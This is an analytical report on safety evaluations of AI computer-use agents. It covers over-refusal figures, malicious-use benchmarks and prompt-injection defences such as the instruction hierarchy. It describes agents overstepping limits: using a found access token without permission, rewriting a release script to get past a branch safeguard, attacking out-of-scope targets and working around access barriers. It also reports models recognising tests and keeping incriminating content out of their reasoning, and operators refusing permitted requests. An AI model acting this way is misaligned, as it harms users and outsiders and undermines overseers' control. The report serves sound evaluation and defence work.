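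StrongREJECT is an academic test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). In May, OpenAI listed the older Operator at 0.37 and o3 Operator at 0.97. In January, however, it had listed Operator at 0.66 and plain GPT-4o at 0.37. OpenAI may have copied the wrong column or changed the measure, which has a different name in each document. Either way, the difference between 0.37 and 0.97 is not a reliable estimate of how much the new model improved.

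### What caution costs

A model can refuse more harmful requests by refusing more requests overall. OpenAI compared Operator with GPT-4o on ChatGPT's standard test set, and neither gave an unsafe answer, but Operator refused 45% of the permitted requests while GPT-4o refused 10%. On a harder set of harmful requests, Operator answered safely 92% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. OpenAI said it had tuned Operator to be especially cautious for its first release.

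Tests of over-refusal tend to use permitted requests that resemble forbidden ones, such as Anthropic's question about how to store ammunition safely at home. Operator's 45% therefore doesn't mean that it would have refused nearly half of all grocery orders. If such requests made up 2% of an agent's work (an invented figure), Operator would wrongly refuse 0.9% of everything it received and GPT-4o 0.2%. Most users would hardly notice the difference, but a pharmacist ordering stock might notice it every day.

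o3 Operator improved on both measures. It refused more harmful tasks than its predecessor and fewer permitted ones, and a general shift towards caution or leniency can't produce both changes. The model must have become better at distinguishing the two kinds of request. Since OpenAI had partly reused the first Operator's safety data, much of the gain probably came from o3's stronger reasoning.

ChatGPT agent's 89% is harder to interpret because there is no matching over-refusal rate. The agent may have become more lenient in general, which would also mean fewer mistaken refusals, or it may have become worse at recognising transfers it should refuse. One result in OpenAI's card counts against general leniency. On a test of social bias, many of the agent's wrong answers were refusals to answer multiple-choice questions that it had enough information, and permission, to answer.

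By 2026, OpenAI was trying to avoid applying the same caution to everyone. It reported that the cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models. It acknowledged that this could inconvenience harmless users, who could retry a blocked request on a less capable model. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. This spares most people the extra refusals, but it depends on OpenAI flagging the right users.

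### Anthropic's tests of malicious computer use

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a test of malicious computer use but gives no score for it. Anthropic's staff wrote some scenarios to cover different parts of its usage policy and adapted others from real misuse that its monitoring had found. They looked at whether Claude would perform a harmful task, how it did so, and how efficiently. Efficiency matters because an agent that creates fake accounts slowly is of little use to a fraudster.

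Claude engaged more deeply with ambiguous scenarios than earlier releases did, and sometimes looked for a legitimate reason behind a malicious request. This can reduce over-refusal. For example, a model that considers legitimate reasons will be more useful to a security consultant who wants a list of staff email addresses for a phishing drill. But a criminal can claim the same reason, or give none if the model supplies one unprompted.

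Anthropic responded before release with harmlessness training, which teaches a model to avoid harmful behaviour, and with new instructions on appropriate computer use. It also added monitoring, and if it finds an account breaking the rules, it can add instructions to the model's prompt, withdraw computer use, or ban the account or its organisation. These steps help mainly against repeat offenders, because the first harmful task may be finished before anyone reviews it.

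Anthropic's card gives Opus 4 a safety score of 88% without safeguards. That score is for malicious coding, though readers could easily mistake it for the missing score. It averages the results of three tests, which use 150 clearly prohibited requests, 50 harmful borderline requests and 50 harmless borderline requests. If the three tests count equally and the harmless set rewards compliance, a model that refused everything would score 67%. The 88% therefore combines how well the model refuses harmful requests with how well it avoids refusing harmless ones, and the average doesn't show which was weaker. Anthropic reports a score close to 100% with its safeguards added.

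In ordinary conversation, Opus 4 responded harmlessly to 98.43% of clearly prohibited requests and refused only 0.07% of harmless requests on sensitive topics. Anthropic ran tens of thousands of prompts for each test. The model's score in the coding tests was lower, at 88%. This may mean that it refuses less reliably when it takes actions, but the coding tests also included borderline requests, which would lower the score in any setting.

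According to the same card, early versions of Opus 4 were too willing to follow harmful instructions from whoever set up the system, and some readily helped to plan terrorist attacks when told to. Anthropic found that it had accidentally left a relevant dataset out of the training. It restored the data, made other changes over several rounds, and judged the problem largely solved. Because of the other changes, we can't tell how much the missing data mattered, but the episode suggests that a capable model can still lack refusals its developer thought it had taught.

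Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, an update to Opus 4, three months later. Its *System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that the two models showed "similar levels of compliance" with malicious computer-use requests. Anthropic kept the same safeguards and again gave no score.

In another test in the addendum, however, Opus 4.1 cooperated with serious misuse about 25% less often than Opus 4. An auditing model based on Opus 4 held 1,160 simulated conversations with each model, built from 290 scenarios, many of them extreme. The improvement may not have extended to computer use, or the computer-use test may have been too coarse to detect a change of that size. Scores and case numbers would help show which explanation is right. Both cards date from 2025, so neither is evidence about how Claude Opus 5 handles such requests.

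### Grading what the agent did

An agent's final reply is often a poor record of what it did. The table shows how two graders would judge the earlier false restaurant reviews task, one reading only the final reply and the other checking every action.

| What the agent does | Final reply | Judged by the reply | Judged by the actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines at once | "I can't help with that." | Safe | Safe |
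| Posts three reviews, then stops | "I can't help with that." | Safe | Unsafe |
| Posts all twelve | "All done." | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Posts none and offers to help with an honest review | "I can help you describe your own visit." | Safe | Safe |
| Tries to post them but can't log in | "All done." | Unsafe | Depends on the rule |

The second row is the most serious problem for a grader who sees only replies, because the agent appears to have refused but three false reviews are online. This can't happen in the same way in a chat test, where the reply contains everything the model has done.

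The fourth row shows why OpenAI now measures "safe completion" as well as refusal. A safe completion is any response that stays within policy, including one that helps with a permitted part of the request. An agent that always declines can score well on this measure, so testers also need to report over-refusal.

In the last row, the agent tried to do harm and failed. If the tester counts only completed harm, an agent that fails for lack of skill looks safe. Saban had a related problem in his browser tests. GPT-4o completed none of the multi-step tasks, even without an attack, because it kept clicking the same spot and never typed. A model with that limitation would also fail to post false reviews, but a more capable model that was just as likely to attempt the task would succeed.

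For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI evaluated the safety of the agent's actions as well as its final response. The test conversations represented difficult cases from real use, including some in which the model could act in services the user had connected to ChatGPT. OpenAI reports that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at recognising potential harm and avoiding harmful actions, including when users asked for help planning violence or committing fraud. Astra also refused fewer harmless requests in a separate comparison on conversations, so the improvement in safety probably didn't come from refusing more requests of every kind.

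OpenAI ran its content tests for Astra without the safeguards it places around the model, so the tests measure what training achieved. It also built them around cases that its existing models had handled badly. This makes the tests harder, but it can favour a new model. If OpenAI chose cases because Sol had failed them, an equally safe model with different weaknesses would pass some of them and appear safer. OpenAI describes the agentic tests as similar to the earlier ones, so they may have the same problem. Choosing cases without regard to Sol's failures would avoid it.

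Astra's results also may not apply to later models. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an addendum to the Astra card for GPT-6.1 Terra, along with October 2026 updates for two smaller GPT-6 models.

### Independent tests of harmful requests

Outside researchers have tested harmful requests on different models from those in the cards, or with quite different tasks. *OS-Harm* (Kuntz et al., 2025) is a benchmark of 150 tasks on a desktop computer, divided into deliberate misuse by the user, prompt injection and the model's own misbehaviour. Kuntz and colleagues tested models including o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and used a language model to judge the record of each attempt. All the models complied directly with many of the misuse requests.

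None of these results can be used to check a score in a developer's card. OpenAI didn't build Operator on o4-mini. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use may have learned refusals in its further training that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked. The Opus 4 card includes Claude 3.7 Sonnet for comparison, but gives no score for it on the test of malicious computer use.

*AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests a subtler form of misuse, using 2,653 tasks in which no single step looks harmful. Typically, the agent has to repair or complete something in a realistic working folder, and the only way to finish produces a harmful result, such as stolen data or a destroyed system. The average task has between 11 and 12 steps. A model trained to recognise harmful requests may find nothing to refuse at the start, and has to detect partway through that the work is leading to harm.

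The researchers ran the tasks in three agent programs. Another model, Gemini-3-Flash, read the full record of each attempt and decided whether the agent had done harm. The attack success rate per task ranged from 20.4% to 82.9%. Six models ran in both of the two main programs, OpenClaw and Claude Code:

| Model | Harmful in OpenClaw | Harmful in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 24.1% | 20.4% |
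| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 64.1% | 57.8% |
| Kimi-K2 | 71.1% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 63.0% | 65.6% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 50.0% | 78.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | 70.8% | 82.9% |

Three of the six models acted harmfully more often in OpenClaw and three did so more often in Claude Code, although Feng and colleagues write that rates were consistently higher in OpenClaw. The choice of program mattered a great deal for some models. Kimi-K2 was harmful in about 71% of tasks in one program and 25% in the other. For most rows, the percentages by category fit a sample of about 1,000 tasks, not the full 2,653. Sampling error would still be only about three percentage points either way, far too little to explain Kimi-K2's gap.

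The 82.9% result with Claude Code is not evidence about Claude's refusals. Claude Code is Anthropic's program for coding agents, but here it ran models from other companies, and the results table includes no Claude or OpenAI models. The result therefore doesn't correspond to any model version in an Anthropic or OpenAI system card. Claude Code also works through typed commands and files, so much of the benchmark doesn't test agents that operate a screen.

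The absolute rates are also uncertain. The researchers tested candidate tasks with Qwen3-Coder and discarded those that were incoherent or wouldn't run. If a refusal sometimes made a task look unworkable, the final set would contain too many tasks that this model was willing to complete, which would inflate its 73.6% rate. The researchers also used an automated judge for the final results, and the tasks were designed to make the harm hard to see. The large differences between categories are still informative. Models tended to do more harm when it looked like routine system work, such as setting a program to keep running, and several were better at resisting attempts to extract their hidden instructions.

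The 793-episode browser benchmark that Saban released in June 2026 comes closer to the model versions that developers tested, with main results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both of which have system cards. But the user in every task is honest and the attacks come from instructions planted in the pages, so the attack success rates don't measure whether either model would refuse a malicious user. Researchers could test this by adapting the benchmark's eight mock websites, which include a bank, a shop and a mailbox, so that the user makes harmful requests and every action the agent takes is recorded.

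## Staying within what the user asked

An agent can also do harm when the request is innocent and nobody is attacking it. Suppose a user asks an agent to free up 20 gigabytes by emptying the Downloads folder, but the folder holds only 12. The agent also deletes some old videos from another folder and reports that it has freed 20 gigabytes.

The agent deleted videos that the user never told it to delete. It read the screen correctly and deleted the files it targeted, so this differs from a simple mistake like misreading a label and opening the wrong folder. It is also more than a missed confirmation, which would have been emptying Downloads, as the user had ordered, without asking first.

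Asking the user to confirm would have saved the videos, so a good confirmation policy also reduces this kind of harm. But it only works if the agent treats deleting the videos as a new decision rather than part of the job. Some overreach also involves steps that a confirmation policy is unlikely to list. In a test on coding tasks, OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra investigate why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret access token in the service's settings and used it to read Slack messages as that service. The user had asked for debugging but hadn't given permission to use the token.

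In another case, a user told Astra to make emergency changes and release them directly from an unreviewed branch (a separate copy of the code). A safeguard allowed releases only from the main branch, so Astra changed the release script to make an exception. OpenAI counted this as a serious violation, although one could argue that the user authorised it by asking for that release. OpenAI attributes most such behaviour in coding to eagerness to finish the task and to reading instructions as allowing anything they don't clearly forbid.

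### Undoing its own changes and nobody else's

Agents are especially likely to destroy data when they clean up files that other people are also editing. Suppose an agent spends an hour revising a folder of reports while the user corrects two of them by hand. The user then tells the agent to undo its work. The quickest way is to restore the whole folder to how it was an hour earlier, but that would also erase the user's corrections.

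For GPT-5.4, OpenAI trained agents to undo their own changes after long runs while protecting simulated user work. OpenAI calls the user work "implicit", which presumably means that nothing told the agent which changes were the user's, so it would have to keep track of its own. OpenAI doesn't explain how it simulated the user's edits or what it rewarded.

It reports three scores, on which 1.00 is perfect. Destructive action avoidance measures whether the agent preserves the user's changes and avoids accidental destruction. The other two come from harder tests with long runs. OpenAI repeated all three measurements for GPT-5.5.

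| Model | Destructive action avoidance | User work preserved, long runs | Perfect reversion, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

The general avoidance score poorly predicts how models perform in long runs. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 12 points higher than its predecessor on avoidance but did worse on both of the harder measures and almost never reversed its work perfectly. GPT-5.4 then scored slightly lower on avoidance but far higher on preserving the user's work, which the new training was meant to improve.

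GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5.4 mainly in undoing its own changes. The score for perfect reversion rose from 0.18 to 0.52, while the score for preserving the user's work rose only from 0.53 to 0.57. If these scores are shares of runs, GPT-5.5 still damaged the user's work in 43% of them. If a reversion also counts as perfect only when the user's work survives, GPT-5.4 fully undid its changes in about a third of the runs where it preserved that work, and GPT-5.5 did so in about nine-tenths. OpenAI chose difficult cases, so the rate of damage in ordinary use should be lower, but a user who works alongside an agent for hours still has good reason to keep a backup.

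These tests cover files and cleanup. They don't show that an agent that has learned to leave a colleague's edits alone will do the same with a colleague's calendar entries when it works through a browser.

### Astra in a simulated workplace

The workplace tests described earlier are closer to ordinary computer use. They cover unauthorised transactions, data leaks and weakened security. OpenAI ran each model with and without the written confirmation policy that users get by default.

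| Unintended outcome | Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | Sol, with policy | Terra, with policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 5.7% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.6% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised external communication | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 6.6% | 1.4% |
| Security weakening | 8.1% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
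| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Circumventing restrictions | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The rate fell most without the policy, from 18.8% to 3.4% overall and from 38.0% to 6.8% for transactions. These drops are a fair measure of what changed in the model itself. With the policy, the overall rate fell from 8.0% to 3.0%, so a user who switched from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra would see an improvement closer to threefold than fivefold.

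With the written policy, Sol's rate for transactions was 7.4%, close to the 6.8% for Astra, the newer model, without it. For messages to outsiders, Sol's rate was still 8.4% with the policy, compared with 1.7% for Astra without it. A purchase is easy to describe in a rule, but whether a message should leave the company depends on who is asking, what it contains and who will read it. A model probably has to learn that judgement in training.

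With the policy, Astra and GPT-5.6 Terra were within half a point of each other on both transactions and data exfiltration. Most of the difference behind Astra's lower overall rate must come from other categories, particularly external communication.

The policy also did not reduce data exfiltration by Astra, which was 4.3% without it and 4.5% with it. One possible reason is that private data often leaks as part of an action the user wants. For example, the agent may ask before emailing a client, and the user may approve without noticing that the attached spreadsheet has a second sheet with everyone's salaries.

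The category rates can't be added together. Sol's transaction rate is about twice its overall rate, which would be impossible if both were shares of the same set of tasks. OpenAI must have calculated each category's rate over a different set. It doesn't give the number of tasks next to the rates, so a 0.0% could be based on a few dozen cases or several hundred.

OpenAI describes the training behind these results only in outline. It had Astra work through many examples of how to apply general principles, including what common sense means for an agent. It also trained the model to take care with consequential actions and penalised cheating and unauthorised actions when they arose in other tasks. OpenAI doesn't report results for versions of Astra trained without one of these elements, so it is unclear which of them produced the improvement.

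### When the agent meets a restriction

An agent may look for a way around whatever is blocking it. OpenAI tested this in three settings, without the safeguards that normally surround the model.

One test used Auto-review, a feature of Codex in which a second model checks certain commands and can reject them. Each run began just after a rejection, which came with an instruction not to try anything substantially similar. The agent could stop, look for a safer method, repeat the command in another form, or exploit a deliberate weakness in the reviewer's setup. Astra never tried to get around the rejection. Sol tried in 5% of runs, nearly always by repeating the command in another form, and exploited the weakness in 0.3%.

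Another test put the barrier in the work environment, for example as an "access denied" error or a notice about a content policy. Sol looked for another way to finish in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI says most of these situations were low-stakes. The wording of the barriers may partly explain the contrast with Auto-review. Auto-review rejections specify what the agent must not do next, whereas an access error only shows that one attempt failed, and an agent can take this as a reason to try another route.

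The remaining test had no barrier. It used ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which the agent has permission to attack one target and proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI picked the hardest exercises and hid a second flag in nearby infrastructure that the agent had no permission to attack. This infrastructure was a honeypot, a target planted to see whether the agent would attack it. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned exercise honestly in 1.3% of runs.

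OpenAI designed the honeypot test after an incident in July 2026, when its agents broke out of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI says it did not build honeypots into Astra's training to match the test. It created the Auto-review and warning tests after training finished, so Astra can't have learned the answers to those two tests. That makes the results better evidence of a general habit than scores on familiar material. But OpenAI knew from the incident what kind of failure to worry about, and its training already penalised unauthorised actions, so an unfamiliar kind of overreach would be a harder test.

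### Permission that changes during the work

Most of these tests involve one task with fixed limits, but a dot, one of OpenAI's always-on agents, may work for days while its user changes the plan. OpenAI tested how dots respond when permission changes partway through a task, such as when someone withdraws access to an account. Dots behaved correctly in 45 of 49 episodes, including all 17 in which the change was explicit. OpenAI describes the limits in the four failures as somewhat ambiguous. The 17 successes are encouraging, but an agent that failed in 16% of such cases would still pass all 17 about one time in 20.

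Dots did worse over a chain of tasks. Each episode had an initial task, five or ten related tasks, and a final task. What the agent was allowed to do often changed between tasks without notice, and the agent had to infer the current limits from business records and earlier decisions. For example, an agent might be allowed to use a client list for an invoice in the morning but not to copy names from it into a newsletter that afternoon.

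OpenAI found no severe breaches but found moderate violations in 8.6% of episodes with five tasks in between and 19.7% of those with ten. The violations included carrying information from one task to another and editing a shared document.

Longer chains give an agent more chances to overstep, so some increase is expected. But if each task carried the same independent risk, a rate of 8.6% over seven tasks would grow to about 14% over twelve, which is below the observed 19.7%. The rest of the increase may be chance, or the agent may lose track of limits as the history gets longer. In either case, a user could reduce the risk by starting unrelated work in a new session.

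### Ordinary requests with harmful results

Outside researchers have tested a related problem, in which an agent carries out an innocent instruction without noticing that the result will be harmful. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, introduced OS-BLIND, a benchmark of 300 handwritten tasks on an Ubuntu desktop, with applications including a browser, office programs and a simulated mailbox. Every instruction sounds like everyday work. In one type of task, the user asks the agent to forward a document to someone outside the organisation, and the document contains confidential login details.

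The researchers ran each task three times, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, caused harm in at least one run on 73.0% of the tasks. The share of individual runs that caused harm could be as low as 24%, if each affected task went wrong only once, or as high as 73%, if each went wrong all three times. It would be about 35% if every run carried the same independent risk.

The scoring was otherwise fairly strict about what counts as harm. For instance, an agent that visited a phishing site passed if it didn't submit personal information. For 250 tasks, GPT-4o judged each run against written notes on which actions were harmful. Its verdicts on Claude Sonnet 4.5 closely matched those of human experts, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.945 (a measure of agreement that allows for chance, where 1 is perfect). The other 50 tasks used pop-ups, and the researchers scored them by where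 the agent clicked.

In only 141 of the benchmark's 300 tasks does the harm come from carrying out the task, without an outside trap. In the other 159, the danger is already in the environment, as phishing pages, scam emails, illegal content or misleading pop-ups. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caused harm in 62.4% of the first group and 82.4% of the second. Claude Opus 4.5 caused harm less often, in 40.4% and 54.7%, or 48% overall.

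Even the 62.4% doesn't measure quite the same thing as OpenAI's workplace tests. An agent that forwards the document with the login details has done what the user asked, but failed to see that he wouldn't have asked if he had known what was in the file. The agent that deleted the videos from the laptop did something the user hadn't asked for. Training an agent to follow instructions narrowly would help prevent deletions like that one, but could make the agent more likely to forward the login details.

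Ding and colleagues found that Claude was much more likely to refuse when they rewrote the same tasks with openly malicious instructions. Its safety behaviour mostly appeared in the first few steps and rarely returned later. This fits the earlier finding on harmful requests that models have trouble recognising harm that builds up over innocent-looking steps. In OS-BLIND, the user doesn't know about the harm either, so checking the user's intentions at the start wouldn't help.

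The rate rose from 73.0% to 92.7% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked inside CoAct-1, a system in which one model (here GPT-5) divides the job into smaller tasks and another carries them out on the screen. The rate was still about 91% when Claude filled both roles, so GPT-5 can't be the main cause. The researchers argue that the smaller tasks hide the purpose of the whole job. But the comparison isn't quite even. Claude had at most 15 steps when it worked alone, while CoAct-1 allowed up to five rounds of five steps, which gave the agent more time to complete something harmful.

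OS-BLIND's single-agent results cover Claude and several open-source models but not Astra or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they can't confirm or contradict OpenAI's workplace figures.

### Whether good behaviour carries over

OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past Codex tasks to estimate how Astra would behave in real work. It kept each conversation up to the final turn and then had Astra or Sol take over. Another model simulated the software's responses. A monitor flagged actions a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission or switching off a monitoring system.

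Astra received 34 of these serious flags and Sol received 73. The difference is too large to be due to chance, and Astra's rate is low, at about one task in 1,600. But these were coding tasks inside an AI company, whose employees may give clearer instructions than the public does. The monitor also flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for login credentials, so Astra did not improve on every kind of overreach.

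A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Astra's written reasoning showed such recognition in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had shown this recognition, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Openly expressed awareness therefore probably does not explain the improvement.

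It is harder to rule out that a model knows it is being tested but doesn't say so. OpenAI also found that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what appears in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. Reading a model's reasoning becomes less informative as that ability grows. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests were not substantial evidence either for or against the model.

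OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at launch on 3 September, calls Astra better aligned than Sol but doesn't mention evaluation awareness or the limits of generalisation alongside that claim. Six days later, OpenAI revised the system card to warn that the absence of failures in these tests doesn't establish reliable behaviour elsewhere, and that the honeypot result gives only limited evidence about other tasks.

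### Astra in the AI Security Institute's simulations

On 28 September, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published a direct test of this and reported that Astra performs unsanctioned attacks in simulations. In a simulated cybersecurity exercise, Astra completed an attack on software outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

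AISI switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity. Other AI models simulated every response, so no real system was at risk. The 29.2% figure applies to the model without those classifiers in a difficult cyber exercise, and isn't an estimate of how often Astra would exceed its instructions while booking a hotel.

OpenAI's honeypot test also used hard hacking exercises without cyber safeguards, yet Astra's rate there was 0%. Both results can be right because OpenAI planted a shortcut close to the assigned target, while AISI made the wider internet appear to be open by accident. AISI also modelled its scenario on real attacks. An agent may have learned to leave nearby infrastructure alone without learning that it needs permission to use an open internet connection.

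Astra looked much safer than Sol in OpenAI's test but worse in AISI's. Greater skill could explain part of this difference, because AISI's headline figure counts completed attacks, and a weaker model may try and fail. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in a separate AISI exercise, where the agents had permission to attack a simulated company network, GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol in none. But skill can't be the whole explanation if Astra also started more unsanctioned activity, and AISI did find a higher rate of such activity overall.

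Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither Sol nor GPT-5.5 ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A real product that automatically answers an agent's questions would recreate this part of the test.

AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have noticed it was in a simulation. This could have made it look more dangerous than it is, since an agent might attack only because it had correctly concluded that nothing was real, whereas in OpenAI's tests the same kind of awareness could have made the model look safer than it is. However, models from other developers have wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before overstepping their limits in real incidents, so an agent that attacks only when it believes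 it is in a test could still do real harm.

Overreach has also occurred outside simulations. Besides the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its cyber evaluations, after a configuration error left a test environment connected to the internet. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and opened non-public files. These incidents show that such failures can affect outsiders, but not how often they occur, because nobody has published how many comparable runs ended without trouble.

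Clearer instructions made a large difference in AISI's earlier results, which OpenAI included in the Astra card. When the exercise didn't say whether the internet was in scope, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12.0%). When AISI ruled the internet out more explicitly, Astra mostly obeyed, attacking outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. Neither OpenAI's card nor Help Net Security explains why the later headline rate was higher, at 29.2%, so the two figures don't establish a trend. In a set of runs selected as more likely to go out of bounds, Astra always considered the scope in its reasoning but still often went beyond what was intended.

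## Training models to ignore instructions found on the screen

To stay within what the user asked, an agent has to know which words are the user's. Most of the text it reads in a browser comes from other sources, including shops, advertisers and anyone who emails the user. Developers train agents to use that text as information without obeying it. This is difficult because an agent has to follow some on-screen instructions to finish almost any task.

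### Why an agent can't ignore every instruction on a page

A model receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the latest screenshot as a single sequence. Markers show where each part begins, so a model can learn to treat the parts differently, but nothing guarantees that it will. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, attribute the success of injected instructions to models' imperfect ability to distinguish instructions from data. They also found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack, presumably because they also follow the attacker's instructions better.

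Screenshots make it even harder for the model to tell who wrote what. One image may contain a shop's order form, an advertisement and a customer's review with no markers between them, so the model has to infer the author of each from the layout and wording.

The checkout form for a pair of running shoes has instructions to enter a postcode, accept the terms and press "Continue". An agent that ignored every instruction on the screen could not place the order. It can safely follow these instructions because they are steps in the purchase the user requested. But the form might also have a field for the buyer's passport number that looks like the other fields, and the agent has to notice that the purchase doesn't require this information.

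A user who tells an agent to "do the things on my list" wants it to follow instructions on the screen. If the list includes "cancel the gym membership", the agent should cancel it, although the request never mentioned a gym. But if colleagues can edit the list, it may contain an item the user never saw, and the screenshot may not show who added it. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about the agent in the Atlas browser, advises users to avoid broad requests because wide latitude makes it easier for planted text to influence the agent. A user who hands over a to-do list can't easily follow that advice, because he is asking the agent to use that latitude.

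An email asking the user to complete a survey falls between these cases. In a sample exchange that OpenAI published with Operator, the user only tells the agent to check his email. The agent finds a message with a survey link, apparently sent by the user himself, and asks whether to open the link and take the survey. Asking is a good response because the message could be a reminder he sent himself or a forgery. However, the agent also tells him that the email is "from you" and that he had requested the survey. It treats the apparent sender as the real one, and a user in a hurry might approve for that reason.

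### The instruction hierarchy

OpenAI's general approach is to rank the sources of instructions. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) puts the system message first, then the user, then tool outputs, which include web pages. It compares a model without such a ranking to a computer on which every program runs with full privileges. OpenAI later added a level for developers, so the order in *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) is system, developer, user, tool.

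Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, express the ranking as a formal rule. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that the instructions from role *i* allow, counting from the top role down. Then:

- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if the two sets overlap
- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, if they don't

The model ignores an instruction from a lower role if following it would mean disobeying a higher role, and otherwise follows it. Suppose a developer tells a model acting as a maths tutor not to give away answers. If a pupil asks for hints in Spanish, the tutor gives them, because that doesn't break the developer's rule, but it ignores a demand for the answer.

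The rule gives the right result for the postcode field, because filling it in is compatible with buying shoes. Read literally, it gives the wrong result for the survey. The user asked the agent to check his email, and the agent can do that and also complete the survey, so under the rule it should obey. The same is true of any planted instruction that the user didn't think to forbid. The rule protects him only if the model takes his request to exclude anything unrelated to it. Wallace and colleagues include this condition by calling a lower-ranked instruction misaligned if it either opposes a higher-ranked one or is unrelated to it. Their definition covers the survey, but for the to-do list the model must also recognise that the user has made the items part of his request.

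Wallace and colleagues taught the model this ranking with two kinds of training examples. For instructions the model should follow, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces and placed them at different levels of the ranking. The model learned to respond as if the whole request had come from the top level. For instructions it should ignore, the model learned to respond as if it had never seen them.

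Web pages needed an extra step. The researchers took existing examples of a model browsing the web and used reinforcement learning to train a second model to insert instructions into the search results, rewarding it when it confused the first model. They then trained the first model to give the same answer it had given without the inserted instructions.

In this version, the researchers treated every instruction found while browsing as one to ignore. They acknowledged that this was a simplification, and their examples include a "click here" link for a basketball score, which a model should follow. The simplification does little harm when a chatbot is summarising search results, but it would stop a computer-use agent from completing a checkout form.

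They also trained only on text. For comparison, they wrote a prompt that spelled out the ranking and placed instructions in images above text from tools. A screenshot is both an image and a tool output, so its place in that ranking is unclear.

Training worked much better than that prompt, and combining the two sometimes worked best. But Johann Rehberger examined the hierarchy in GPT-4o mini that July and found that it had little effect on common injections (reported in Willison, 2024, *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini*).

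Guo and colleagues replaced the fixed examples with an attacker that works during training. It writes a conflicting message, checks whether the current model resists, and revises the message until it stops or runs out of attempts. The model then trains on the final version. The tasks are easy, such as answering only "yes" or "no", so that a failure reflects poor handling of the conflict rather than a lack of skill. A short program marks each response, which avoids the errors an AI judge would make.

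After this training, an experimental version of GPT-5 Mini obeyed the higher-ranked instruction in 94.1% of cases on average over 16 tests, up from 84.1%. Giving yes-or-no answers is very different from shopping on a website, but OpenAI reports that the model also got better at resisting injections in tool outputs. Pass-or-fail marking also treats all violations alike, although an agent that adds an unwanted link to an answer does the user far less harm than one that forwards his tax return. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that no earlier published method had built the severity of a violation into the training objective.

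### What training added to Operator

When OpenAI launched Operator, it provided a rare comparison of a computer-use agent with and without this kind of training. OpenAI collected 31 prompt injection scenarios and measured how often the agent followed the injected instructions.

| Version of Operator | Susceptibility |
|---|---|
| No mitigations | 62% |
| Prompting only | 47% |
| Final model | 23% |

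A prompt warning the model about the danger lowered its susceptibility by 15 percentage points, and the final model's susceptibility was another 24 points lower. OpenAI doesn't say whether the final model also received the prompt, but either way the 24-point drop is the best available estimate of what training added.

The estimate is rough because it rests on only 31 scenarios. Neither 62% nor 47% corresponds to a whole number of scenarios out of 31, so OpenAI probably ran each one several times and averaged the results, but repeated runs don't make up for having so few scenarios. If we treat the three results as separate samples of 31, the gain from prompting could easily be due to chance, and the gain from training is just large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

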